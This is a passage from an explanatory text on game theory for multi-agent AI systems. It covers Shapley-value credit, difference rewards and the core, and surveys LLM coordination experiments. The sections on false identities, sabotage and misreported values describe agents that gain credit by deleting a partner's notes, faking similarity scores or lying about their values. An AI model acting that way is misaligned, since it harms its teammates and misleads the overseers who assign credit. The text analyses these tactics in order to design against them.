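Suppose two agents choose effort levels e₁ and e₂, their output is e₁ + e₂, and effort *e* costs an agent e²/2. The cost could be a company's spending on computing time. The total surplus, output minus both costs, is highest when each effort is 1. Output is then 2, the costs are ½ each, and the surplus is 1.

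If the agents split the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces. Agent 1's payoff is (e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2, which is highest at e₁ = ½. Both agents choose ½, so the output is 1 and the surplus is only 0.75. The division is fair, but both agents would be better off if they could commit to working harder.

The economist Bengt Holmström proved that this problem isn't limited to equal splits. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) gives the conditions for his theorem: shares depend only on total output, they always add up to exactly that output, and the costs and benefits of effort change smoothly. Under these conditions, no sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium.

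The two-agent example shows why. Starting from efforts of 1, an agent that works slightly less and lowers output by a small amount ε saves ε − ε²/2 in costs. To deter this, its share must fall by at least that much. Because the rule can't depend on which agent slacked, both shares must fall by at least that much, for a total of at least 2ε − ε². But the shares must still add up to the output, which has fallen by only ε, so their total can't fall by more than ε.

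The rule can work if the shares need not add up to total output. Suppose each agent receives 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one agent supplies its effort of 1, the other earns 1 − ½ = ½ by doing the same and at most zero by supplying less. Border describes this kind of scheme, and Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, saw running such schemes as a role for a principal outside the team. But the principal keeps everything if output is 1.99, so it could profitably pay one agent to slack off. Both agents doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither would find it worthwhile to supply all the effort alone.

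Later work found exceptions to Holmström's result. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that if agents dislike risk, a rule that punishes all but one of them after a poor result can sometimes restore efficient effort without wasting output. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a team can usually divide its output exactly among its members and still be efficient if the output has enough measurable dimensions. If each agent makes one kind of effort, a team of two needs three dimensions and a larger team needs two. This exception may be useful for software agents because they leave detailed logs.

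The Shapley value can use more information than total output because it draws on what each group of agents would have produced. In the additive example, it credits each agent with exactly its own effort, and both choose the efficient level. The incentive problem returns when agents depend on each other. Suppose output is 2√(e₁·e₂), so neither agent produces anything alone. Efforts of 1 are again best and give a surplus of 1. But the Shapley value splits the output equally whatever the efforts are, so each agent again receives half of what its extra effort adds. Unless both do nothing, each chooses an effort of ½ and the surplus is 0.75, even though the designer has measured everything perfectly.

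*Difference rewards* solve this problem by giving each agent a reward equal to the team's result minus the result with that agent removed or held to a default action. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the method to work on collective learning by Wolpert and Tumer. The simplest version is leave-one-out credit. The amount subtracted does not depend on the agent's own effort, so an agent that raises its difference reward raises the team's result by the same amount. In the example with complementary efforts, each agent's reward is the whole output, and it is an equilibrium for both agents to choose an effort of 1. The two rewards then total 4, but the output is only 2.

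Whether this matters depends on what the credit is for. A developer that trains its own agents can hand out rewards totalling 170 for a score of 100, because a training reward is only a number. Two companies dividing revenue can't distribute more than they earn, so the Shapley value's exact total may be worth some loss of effort to them. They could also split the revenue by Shapley value and specify in a contract how much work each must do.

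### Payoffs without a common unit

A coalition's value is easier to define when the whole team shares one test-suite score than when agents want different things. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, states that describing a coalition S by a single number v(S) assumes that the players measure their payoffs on the same scale and can transfer them freely within the group. Game theorists call this *transferable utility*. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, warned against confusing three ideas: measuring one person's utility, comparing it with another's, and having a "money" that moves between them.

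Suppose two agents can carry out one of two joint plans and get nothing if they don't agree. The first plan is worth 6 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2. The second is worth 2 and 3.

If we add the payoffs, the first plan is better, v is 7, and the Shapley value is 3.5 each. To reach that division, agent 1 would pay agent 2 a sum worth 2.5. If we multiply agent 2's payoffs by ten, which again changes only the unit, the totals become 16 and 32, so the second plan is now better and v is 32. The choice of unit therefore determines both the plan and the division.

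Without transfers, the agents can't get 3.5 each, because agent 2 gets at most 3 under either plan. A lottery over the plans can equalise the payoffs, but only at 2⅔ each.

If companies can pay each other and care only about money, the objection mostly disappears, because dollars are a common scale. It remains serious for agents whose principals disagree about privacy, safety or politics, because there may be no payment that would compensate one side for accepting the other's preferred outcome.

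Shapley later proposed a value for games without transfers. To find it, one assigns each agent a positive weight, multiplies its payoffs by that weight, and computes the ordinary Shapley value as if the weighted payoffs could move freely between agents. The resulting division is a value of the original game if the agents can reach it without any actual transfer. Otherwise, one tries other weights. Shapley's condition in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* is that some scaling must make the outcome both equitable and efficient.

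In the two-plan example, weights of 1 and 2 work. The weighted payoffs are 6 and 2 under the first plan and 2 and 6 under the second, so both plans total 8 and each agent should get 4. A fair coin toss between the plans gives each agent 4 on average, with no payment between them. In the original units, the agents get 4 and 2. If we multiply agent 2's payoffs by ten, its weight falls from 2 to 0.2 and the coin toss is still the answer. With two agents, the method gives the Nash bargaining solution, which Aumann lists among the method's applications.

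The weights come from what the agents can achieve together, so they don't measure whose needs matter more. With three or more agents, the results can also be odd. Suppose A and B earn 5 each if they work together. If either works with C instead, that agent gets 2 and C gets 8. All three together can only choose one of these pairs, perhaps by lottery. A and B should choose each other. But with equal weights, every pair totals 10 and so does the full team, so the Shapley value treats the three agents as interchangeable. Each gets 3⅓ on average, through a lottery that selects A and B only seven times in twelve. A and B each get 1⅔ less than they would by working together without C.

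Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, gave examples in which both this value and an earlier solution by John Harsanyi give results he considered highly counter-intuitive. One possible defence is that C has some power if A can't be sure of reaching B first, because A may then accept 2 from C rather than risk getting nothing. Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, replied that cooperative solutions often have such difficulties, and recommended modelling the bargaining itself. Hart's *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* lists an exchange that shows economists were still arguing about the examples in 1986. Serrano counts three main ways to extend the Shapley value to games without transfers, so a designer whose agents can't pay each other would have to choose one and defend it.

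### Threats from outside a coalition

Conflict also affects what a group can achieve without the others. Shapley defined v(S) as what S can be sure of winning whatever outsiders do. This definition works for the software team, where an absent tester doesn't interfere, but less well when outsiders can do damage.

In the earlier web-service game, each agent can guarantee itself 1 by using the service heavily, and together they can get 6. If payoffs are measured in a common unit, the Shapley value is 3 for each agent. Now suppose B can also crash the service, in which case A would get 0 and B would lose 5. A can no longer guarantee itself anything, so v(A) falls to 0 and the division becomes 2.5 for A and 3.5 for B. B gains 0.5 from this threat, even though carrying it out would hurt B far more than A.

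Shapley noted that his definition is too pessimistic when threats would also hurt the threatener, and referred to a modified version by Harsanyi, which measures a threat by how it changes the difference between the two sides' payoffs. Crashing the service would put B 5 points behind A, so the threat has no force and the division goes back to 3 each. To make this correction, a designer needs to know what each agent could do to the others, and agents may hide that information.

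### Agents that can leave

A division may be fair by Shapley's axioms and still give some agents a reason to leave together. The *core* is the set of divisions under which no coalition could do better on its own. It extends the idea behind Nash equilibrium from single players to groups, although it assumes that groups can make binding agreements.

The software team's Shapley value is in the core. The planner and coder get 86.7 together but would score only 70 as a pair on their own, and no other group would gain by leaving. The Shapley value is always in the core when agents add at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. Every row of the earlier table is then a division in the core, and so is the average of the rows, which is the Shapley value.

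In Shapley's glove market, one player has a right glove and two players have a left glove each. A pair sells for $1, and single gloves are worthless. If the players arrive in random order, the right-glove owner adds $1 unless it arrives first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A left-glove owner adds $1 only if it arrives second, right after the right-glove owner, so each gets 1/6. But the right-glove owner and one left-glove owner get only 5/6 between them. They could leave, sell their pair for the full dollar, and split the extra 1/6. The only division in the core gives the whole dollar to the right-glove owner, since otherwise it could make a better deal with whichever left-glove owner was getting less. The owners of two interchangeable coding agents could likewise be left with nothing if they both need access to one company's database.

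Shapley replied that the core ignores the left-glove owners' bargaining power. If the two negotiated as one, the market would have one seller on each side and they could expect half the dollar. Their combined Shapley value of 1/3 gives them some credit for that possibility. The two solutions can differ widely even in bigger markets. With eight left gloves and seven right ones, Shapley's table gives the left-glove owners about 34 cents each. The core gives them nothing because of one extra glove, which can seem harsh.

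The core can also be empty. Suppose three agents can earn $1 if any two of them agree on how to split it. Whatever division they choose, two of the agents get less than $1 between them and could do better by excluding the third, so no division is in the core. The Shapley value gives each agent a third of the dollar, which is reasonable but no more stable than any other division.

The rules determine whether agents can act on these opportunities. Serrano describes a bargaining procedure by Hart and Mas-Colell that leads self-interested players to the Shapley value. A randomly chosen player proposes a division to everyone. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave with nothing, in which case the rest continue without it. In the simplest version, a rejected proposer always leaves, so it offers the others just what they would expect to get without it.

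For the software team, the results are:

| Proposer | P gets | C gets | T gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| T | 15 | 55 | 30 |
| **Average** | **18.3** | **68.3** | **13.3** |

Each proposer keeps its leave-one-out credit, and the average over proposers is the Shapley value. The procedure works partly because it prevents the right-glove owner from making a separate deal with one left-glove owner. A company can impose such rules on its own agents, but companies on a shared platform can usually leave, so they should check whether the proposed credits lie in the core before relying on them.

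### False identities and duplicated work

The formula takes the list of agents as given. If agents A and B can earn 1 together and nothing apart, each gets 1/2. Suppose A poses as two agents, for example by registering its search step and its writing step separately, and the team needs both. There now appear to be three essential members and each gets 1/3, so A's owner gets 2/3 for the same work. With nine necessary identities, the owner would get 9/10.

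An owner gains credit by splitting an agent's work into necessary parts, but loses credit by registering copies that can replace each other. If A registers two copies that could each do its whole job, the game becomes the glove market with B as the right-glove owner. Each copy gets 1/6, so A's total falls from ½ to 1/3.

In a 1967 paper that modeled landowners who farm together, Shapley found that splitting players into smaller ones hardly changes the values if every player is already small compared with the whole. This may be reassuring for a market with thousands of similar agents, but it doesn't cover an agent that the team can't do without.

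A better remedy is to divide the credit among principals first and let each principal divide its share among its own agents. This requires knowing which principal owns each agent, which digital signatures can help establish. The remedy does not stop separate owners from forming a cartel. For example, the two left-glove owners raise their combined share from 1/3 to 1/2 if they register as one company.

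*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the Shapley value to train teams of language models. It argues that an agent would not benefit from duplicating or sabotaging another agent's work, though both claims need qualifying. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

Suppose agents A and B give the same answer. If B copies A's message, it has nothing to copy when A is absent, so B alone scores 0 and gets no credit. But if B produces the answer independently, either agent alone scores as much as both together, and they split the credit equally. The compiler team's agents, which all fixed the same bug, would have split the credit for it equally, and the Shapley value would not have discouraged the duplication.

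Sabotage can raise an agent's Shapley credit if it also lowers the score the designer measures for the other agent alone. Suppose A and B each score 50 alone and 60 together, so each gets 30. If A spoils B's work only during the joint run and the team scores 50, B still scores 50 when the task is rerun without A. Each agent then gets 25, so A loses 5. But if A deletes notes that B needs in every run, B scores 0 alone and A gets all 50. A gains 20 even though the team's score falls by 10. Leave-one-out credit has the same weakness, since A's credit would rise from 10 to 50. Designers can reduce the risk by starting every test run from a clean copy that no agent could have altered.

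### Misreported values

An automated test suite measures the software team's score, but nobody outside a company can measure how much that company values a plan. If coalition values rely on the agents' own reports, agents have a reason to lie.

Suppose the payoffs from the two plans are now in dollars that the agents can transfer. The first plan is worth $6 to agent 1 and $1 to agent 2. If both report honestly, agent 1 pays agent 2 $2.50 so that each ends up with $3.50. If agent 1 instead claims that the plan is worth only $5 to it, the reported total is $6 and each agent appears entitled to $3. Agent 1 then pays only $2 and actually ends up with $4.

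Agent 2 can do the same. If agent 1 reports $4.50 for the first plan and agent 2 reports nothing, that plan seems to be worth less than the second plan's $5. The agents then choose the second plan and lose $2 of real value.

Leave-one-out payments would make honest reporting each agent's best choice here. Each agent would keep its own benefit and receive a payment equal to the other's reported benefit, so it would want the plan with the highest true total. But each would end up with $7. As with effort, the rule that gives the right incentive doesn't balance, and someone outside the pair would have to contribute the extra $7.

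The sensible response is to base the calculation on things a third party can check, such as test results, invoices or completed sales. Yang and colleagues do this by having one evaluator score the final output, which is reasonable for a team with a common goal. When values conflict, the choice of evaluator becomes part of the dispute, because two companies may agree on what the agents produced but disagree about whether it was good.

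### What replaces an absent agent

To find v(S), a designer must decide how to handle the agents outside S. Yang and colleagues mention three options for this *baseline*. The absent agent can do nothing, a fixed reference model can take its place, or the system can hide its messages from the other agents.

The choice can change the credits considerably. In the software team, the score was zero without the coder. Suppose instead that an older coding model takes over when the coder is absent and scores 30, whether or not the planner and tester help. Groups that include the real coder score the same as before.

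| What replaces the coder | P | C | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3 | 68.3 | 13.3 | 100 |
| Older model that scores 30 | 18.3 | 38.3 | 13.3 | 70 |

The coder loses 30 points, because a replacement could have earned them. The credits now add up to 70, since the formula divides only the improvement over a team made entirely of baselines. Yang and colleagues say the credits add up to the team's score, which is true only if the baseline team scores zero. If the companies rescale the credits to 100, the planner's share rises from 18.3 to 26.2 and the coder's falls to 54.8. The planner's owner would therefore want the formula to assume a strong substitute for the coder, while the coder's owner would want it to assume none.

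Leaving the role empty measures how much the team depends on having a coder at all, while filling it with an available substitute measures how much the team gains from having this particular one. The second baseline seems more relevant when a company is deciding what to pay for the coder, though neither gives the true contribution. Companies that share revenue should write the baseline into their contract before work starts, and use the same kind of substitute for every role unless they have a good reason not to.

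Jiang and colleagues point out that even an agreed baseline may not give stable values for teams of language models. Removing an agent changes the text the others read and may change their responses, so two runs of the same group can produce different scores. The result can also depend on the order the agents act in, while v(S) depends only on who is in the group. A designer can average over repeated runs, but a team of sixteen agents has 65,536 possible groups, so the designer has to sample them.

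Their alternative uses only the run that took place. A language model traces which earlier messages supported each part of the final answer, and the method computes Shapley values from those links. In a medical question-answering task with three agents, it needed 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every group of agents. Its rankings agreed fairly well with those from the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings.

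This avoids choosing a baseline, but it requires trusting the language model's map, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that there is a single correct one. The map also records who supplied a fact, but not whether another agent would have found it. If the tester noticed a bug that the coder was about to fix anyway, the tester would get the credit based on the recorded run, even though the team would have done just as well in a run without the tester.

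## Experiments on language models playing without a shared signal

Language models without a correlating device, mediator or contract can rely only on what their instructions and training give them in common. In experiments, this often works when the best plan is for every agent to do the same thing. It works less well when agents must choose differently, or when each treats a different choice as the obvious one.

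### Copies of one model

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 one-shot games between copies of the same language model. They tested 13 models: Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which run on their developers' servers, and eleven small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The copies could not communicate and had no memory of earlier games. In the two-player games, the researchers gave each copy the payoff table, told it that the other player was running the same model, and instructed it to maximise its own reward. Each copy answered with a probability for each action, and the researchers calculated the expected payoffs from the two answers.

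The score compares the players' total payoff *a* with three reference points. N is the lowest total in any symmetric equilibrium, where all players use the same strategy. O is the highest total of any joint action, and W is the lowest. The score is (*a* − N)/(O − N) if *a* is at least N, and (*a* − N)/(N − W) otherwise. A score of 0 therefore means that the total equals N, 1 means that it equals O, and −1 means that it equals W.

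A positive score can be easy to get. In the paper's opening illustration, two agents both choose option A and get 3 and 2, which counts as beating the mixed equilibrium, where each gets 1.2. But both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium too, so the agents have only beaten players that randomise independently. Or suppose two agents each get 1 if they name the same one of ten options, and nothing otherwise. Naming options at random is a symmetric equilibrium in which they match 10% of the time, so a pair that matches half the time scores 0.44.

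In other games, a high score means something different. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0 means that both agents defect and 1 means that both cooperate, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the database version of Chicken, the best correlated equilibrium has a total of 10.5 and would score only 0.44. A score of 1 would require both agents to yield, although each could gain by pushing. The same scale therefore measures both how well agents settle on one equilibrium and how often they pass up chances to exploit each other.

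Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Battle of the Sexes and a public goods game, where each agent pays privately for a shared benefit. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they put some probability on cooperating, a dominated action, despite their instructions. Evidential decision theory would recommend cooperating with a near-copy, but the models may just have a habit of cooperating. Sinishaw and colleagues always told the models in these games that they faced copies, so the results can't separate these explanations.

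Scores changed little as the number of actions rose from two to ten, and larger open-weight models did not consistently beat smaller ones. The type of game mattered more. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in *anti-coordination* games, where both agents gain by choosing different actions. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, did well in public goods games.

If each copy in a two-action anti-coordination game chooses the first action with probability *p*, the copies differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives a score of −(2*p* − 1)². A score of −0.5 means that each copy chooses the same action about 85% of the time, whereas flipping fair coins would have given the models an expected score of 0.

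The formula also shows that two copies using the same strategy cannot score above 0. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, so something must have led its copies to use different strategies. It was most likely their labels, since the researchers queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, although the paper's discussion says that no player index was available to break the tie. If Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 takes the second, they never collide. A designer who wants copies to divide up tasks could therefore number them and tell them the rule, which would take almost no effort.

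The researchers also rotated the action labels, so that a habit of picking the first option on the list would not be mistaken for coordination. They don't state whether both players in a game saw the same order. If both players did, two copies of a model with that habit would still have picked the same action.

The models did much worse in games between two teams of two or three agents each. Only the open-weight models played these, because the hosted models would have cost too much. In the games with two actions, all eleven models scored above 0 in threshold games, where both teams get a reward only if enough members of each team choose a particular action, but eight of them scored below 0 in three of the other five types of game.

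With three actions, most scores were below 0. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, the best models in the two-action team games, still scored clearly above 0 only in threshold games, at 0.21 and 0.24. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that each extra action gives teammates more ways to split up, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. This explanation is plausible. The two models that coordinated best in pairs never played in teams, so the result may not apply to them.

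### When a model knows it faces a copy

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) compares models that knew they faced a copy with models that didn't. Its main game is Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Both get 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, but then both get 5 instead of 10. She can also switch a light on or off without lowering the payoffs, but nothing in the rules links the light to either animal. Either player can quit for a small reward.

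If Bob always guesses, Alice can expect to score more by signalling than by removing the wall only if she thinks Bob is more than 75% likely to read the light as she intends. She has no good reason to think that about an unfamiliar partner. Even so, pairs of different models usually averaged well below the safe score of 5. When Gemini 3 Pro played Alice, it used "light on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean the dog. Each described its own reading as the usual or natural one.

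GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. Knowing that the partner is a copy helps only if the model has a consistent convention to share. Gemini 3 Pro had one and coordinated well with itself.

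Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, originally played safe in both roles. They removed the wall as Alice and quit as Bob if they saw only a light. When told they faced a copy of themselves, they removed the wall for a dog only about half the time, down from over 95%. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Stronger models therefore aren't reliably better at recognising that no convention exists.

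Agents can also receive a score that measures how similar they are. Suppose an agent in the web-service game believes that the other will make the same choice with probability *s*. If it reasons evidentially, it expects 3*s* from light use and *s* + 4(1 − *s*) from heavy use, so it should choose light use when *s* is above ⅔. This reasoning makes sense only if the score helps predict the other agent's choice.

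Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments from the preprint *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which tested how language models play when given a score for their similarity to the other player. Recent models mostly defect in one-shot social dilemmas, but they generally cooperated more as the reported similarity rose. It made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison of strategies or was a random number. The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. A platform could probably raise cooperation by showing high scores, but an agent could probably do the same by faking a high score to exploit the other.

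### Choices that seem obvious

People often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out. When two people can win a prize by naming the same number from 1 to 100, many people choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*. They help with the selection problem because they use information that isn't in the payoff table, such as the names of the options or their order.

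Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions asked players to pick any answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to coordinate with someone else. The main comparison pooled seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. The researchers asked each question 90 times, with the answers in three different orders.

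The experiments measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of possible answers. Random choice gives a value of about 1. If half the players choose one of five answers and the rest split evenly among the other four, the value is about 1.6.

The models agreed more than people did when asked to pick an option, partly because people's preferences vary, but their lead shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate. The models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. People could use shared cultural knowledge there, while the models tended to choose whatever was central in the list or structure of options.

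Longer reasoning did not help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then picked the first item in a randomly ordered list. Asking the models to choose the answer most culturally relevant to people raised their agreement to human levels or beyond, while asking for the most noticeable answer had little effect. Models from the same family also agreed with one another more than a mixed group did, so a test that uses copies of one model, or models from one family, will overstate how well agents from different developers coordinate.

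Hayler and colleagues found that even an apparently logical convention can fail. In some of their tests, models wrote programs to play Cat & Dog for them. Many of the programs put the animals and the light settings in order and matched first with first, but the order varied. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which paired "cat" with "on". Others coded off and on as 0 and 1, which paired "cat" with "off". A program that worked from a German description could reverse the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in the alphabet.

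A conspicuous label can also draw agents away from a better payoff. In another game, agents had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the rest, while another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either approach works well if both agents use it, but they fail to coordinate if each uses a different one.

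Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a short instruction to avoid any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention or on interchangeable roles. Developers agree on the instruction in advance and give it to all their agents. With it, models playing Cat & Dog consistently removed the wall and got 5. Coordination failures became less common in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But the instruction can make agents too cautious. In games where they could have built up a convention as they played, they kept choosing the safe option.

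Focal points can also work when players' interests partly conflict. In a game called the Bargaining Table, two players each say who should get each disk on a board. If they agree about a disk, its new owner gets its full value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Every complete agreement is a Nash equilibrium, however lopsided, but giving each disk to the nearer player is an obvious way to choose one. Aharon and colleagues paired models with choices that people had made in an earlier study. The table shows average payoffs.

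| Model and instruction | Model's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B, ordinary instruction | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B, ordinary instruction | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B, told to be greedy | 27.3 | 31.5 |

The larger model earned no more than the smaller one, but the people paired with it did much better. Playing greedily didn't raise the greedy model's own payoff, presumably because it led to more contested disks. An evaluation based only on the model's own payoff would have rated the two sizes as equal. Because the people's choices were already fixed, the study can't show how they would have responded to a greedy partner over several games.

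### Talk that binds nobody

*Cheap talk* is communication that is not binding and does not directly affect payoffs. Like a correlating device, it gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. It is more useful in a *Stag Hunt*, where cooperating is best if enough others do the same but risky if they don't.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four agents played a repeated Stag Hunt. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10. If anyone hunted a hare, the hare hunters got 3 each and the stag hunters got nothing. Hunting the stag was therefore worth the risk only if an agent thought the other three were at least 30% likely to all do the same. In one version, each agent could broadcast a single word before choosing.

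In groups of four different models, the share of cooperative choices rose from 0% without talk to 48.3% with it. The agents quickly settled on "stag" as their signal. In groups of two pairs from the same model family, the rate was 52.2% without talk and 50.0% with it. Talk may therefore matter most between agents that have little else in common.

If four agents each independently chose the stag 48.3% of the time, all four would do so in only about 5% of rounds, so a cooperation rate near 50% doesn't mean that half the hunts succeeded. The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the number of rounds as 3 in one place and 10 in another, and reports that the same-family groups with talk earned exactly 30 each time. That would require everyone to hunt the stag for 3 rounds or hares for 10, and neither fits a cooperation rate of 50%. The jump from zero in the mixed groups is probably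 real, but its size needs replication.

Communication helps agents less when they can't trust the messages they receive. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of identical models played a repeated Stag Hunt, announcing their actions one after another. In the main setting, a hunt needed at least three of the five agents. The software secretly reversed some agents' actions and had the same model write a plausible justification for each reversed action. The other agents saw only the reversed version.

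| Agents reversed | Hunts that would have succeeded on the original choices | Hunts that did succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse came directly from the software, which reversed what the agents did as well as what they appeared to say. If all five agents choose the stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter remains and the hunt must fail. The agents' own choices changed much less. Even the 78% doesn't measure undisturbed play, because the agents made those choices after seeing false reports.

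An honest agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag when all the earlier reports it could see said "stag" than when none did. This is only a correlation, and the main setting had no matching games without corruption for comparison. To isolate the effect of false reports, an experimenter would have to falsify the reports but still carry out the actions the agents chose. Logs of such a system should record what each agent chose, what the others saw, and what the system executed. Without a record of the agents' choices, a monitor could mistake a tampered channel for uncooperative agents.

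### Predicting imperfect play

The agents in these experiments rarely play an exact equilibrium, so a designer who wants to predict their behaviour needs a theory that allows for mistakes. In *logit quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better actions more often. A player chooses action *a* with probability proportional to exp(β·v(*a*)), where v(*a*) is the action's expected payoff given how the others play. If β is 0, the player is equally likely to choose any action. As β grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The players still randomise independently, so the theory can't describe correlated choices.

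Zhao and colleagues combine this tolerance for mistakes with correlated equilibrium. Their *correlated quantal response equilibrium* starts from the obedience inequalities but allows each to fail by a limited amount. For every player *i*, recommended action aᵢ and alternative aᵢ′, it requires

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ γ(i, aᵢ).

The left side is what the player would gain by disobeying, weighted by how often the recommendation occurs. The number γ(i, aᵢ) is the *slack*, and setting every slack to zero gives ordinary correlated equilibrium.

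Many distributions usually satisfy these conditions. Zhao and colleagues select the one with the highest *entropy*, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is the one closest to giving every joint action the same probability. Exactly one such distribution always exists. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the conditions, so there is always at least one distribution to select. If two different distributions tied for the highest entropy, their average would also satisfy the conditions and have higher entropy.

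In the database version of Chicken, giving all four outcomes equal probability satisfies the "yield" conditions but breaks the "push" conditions. An agent told to push would face a crash half the time and would do better to yield. The prediction therefore depends on the slack allowed for "push":

| Slack for "push" | Both yield | Only A yields | Only B yields | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 14.8% |
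| 0.1 | 25.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.25 or more | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Even with no slack, each agent's expected payoff is only about 4.2, compared with 5.25 under the best private device. The theory is meant to predict play, and maximum entropy would be a poor rule for choosing recommendations.

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on twelve two-by-two games. Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had earlier recorded how people played these games over 200 rounds, and Zhao and colleagues added 201,600 one-shot decisions by six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They measured error by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows when a prediction gives too little probability to what players did.

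| Players | Distributions fitted | Error, correlated theory | Error, logit theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| Models with models | 432 | 0.2353 | 0.2425 |
| People with models | 144 | 0.1001 | 0.0890 |

The correlated theory's error is 57% lower than the other theory's for people but only 3% lower for models, and it is higher for the mixed pairs. Both theories also describe the models much less accurately than they describe people.

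The comparison favours the correlated theory because it has more adjustable numbers. In a two-by-two game it has four slacks, one for each action of each player, while the logit theory has a single β. The four probabilities it has to match add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. Zhao and colleagues measured the error on the same data they used to choose the slacks, and state that the results do not test prediction on new data. They could have tested this by fitting the theories to the first 100 rounds of human play and predicting the last 100, since the published data separate the two.

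The comparison is fairer if the correlated theory has only one slack for all players and actions. Its average error on human play is then 0.0072, still lower than the logit theory's 0.0093, but it does better in only six of the twelve games, worse in five, and ties in one.

The way the researchers formed the joint distributions is a more basic problem. Each model made its decision in a separate request, with no history, no public signal and no information about which model it faced. Some model pairs came from requests for the same match, but the researchers assembled others afterwards from decisions they had collected separately. Either way, one model's choice could not influence the other's. Any correlation in these pairs must come from chance or from how the researchers collected and combined the decisions, so the better fit is not evidence that the models coordinated.

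The results for the mixed pairs come from multiplying the frequencies of people's choices by those of the models' choices, since no person played against a model. This makes the two sets of choices independent by construction, which fits the logit theory. Correlation is more plausible in the human data, because people in the same group played each other repeatedly and could adapt.

In larger two-player games, the correlated theory fitted better for 111 of 147 pairings of models and the logit theory for 24, while 12 were too close to call. The correlated theory also won all 56 comparisons in a three-player game, though there it had nine slacks to fit and the logit theory had only β. The correlated theory often did badly when models played very consistently. In one three-action game, pairs drawn from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini chose the only pure Nash equilibrium 98% to 99% of the time. The logit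 theory can match this with a higher β, but the correlated theory's maximum-entropy rule still spread probability over other outcomes.

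## Experiments with mediators, contracts and Shapley payments

A designer whose agents have separate goals can give them advice, let a third party act for them, or let them pay one another. Of these options, advice requires the least from the agents but also changes their incentives the least.

### Advice to people

A correlating device can only recommend actions, so it has no effect if agents ignore it. In the 2010 Chicken experiment mentioned earlier, John Duffy and Nick Feltovich found that people followed about 75% of sound recommendations. People generally followed a device only if it met the obedience inequalities and also offered them a higher payoff than the game's Nash equilibria.

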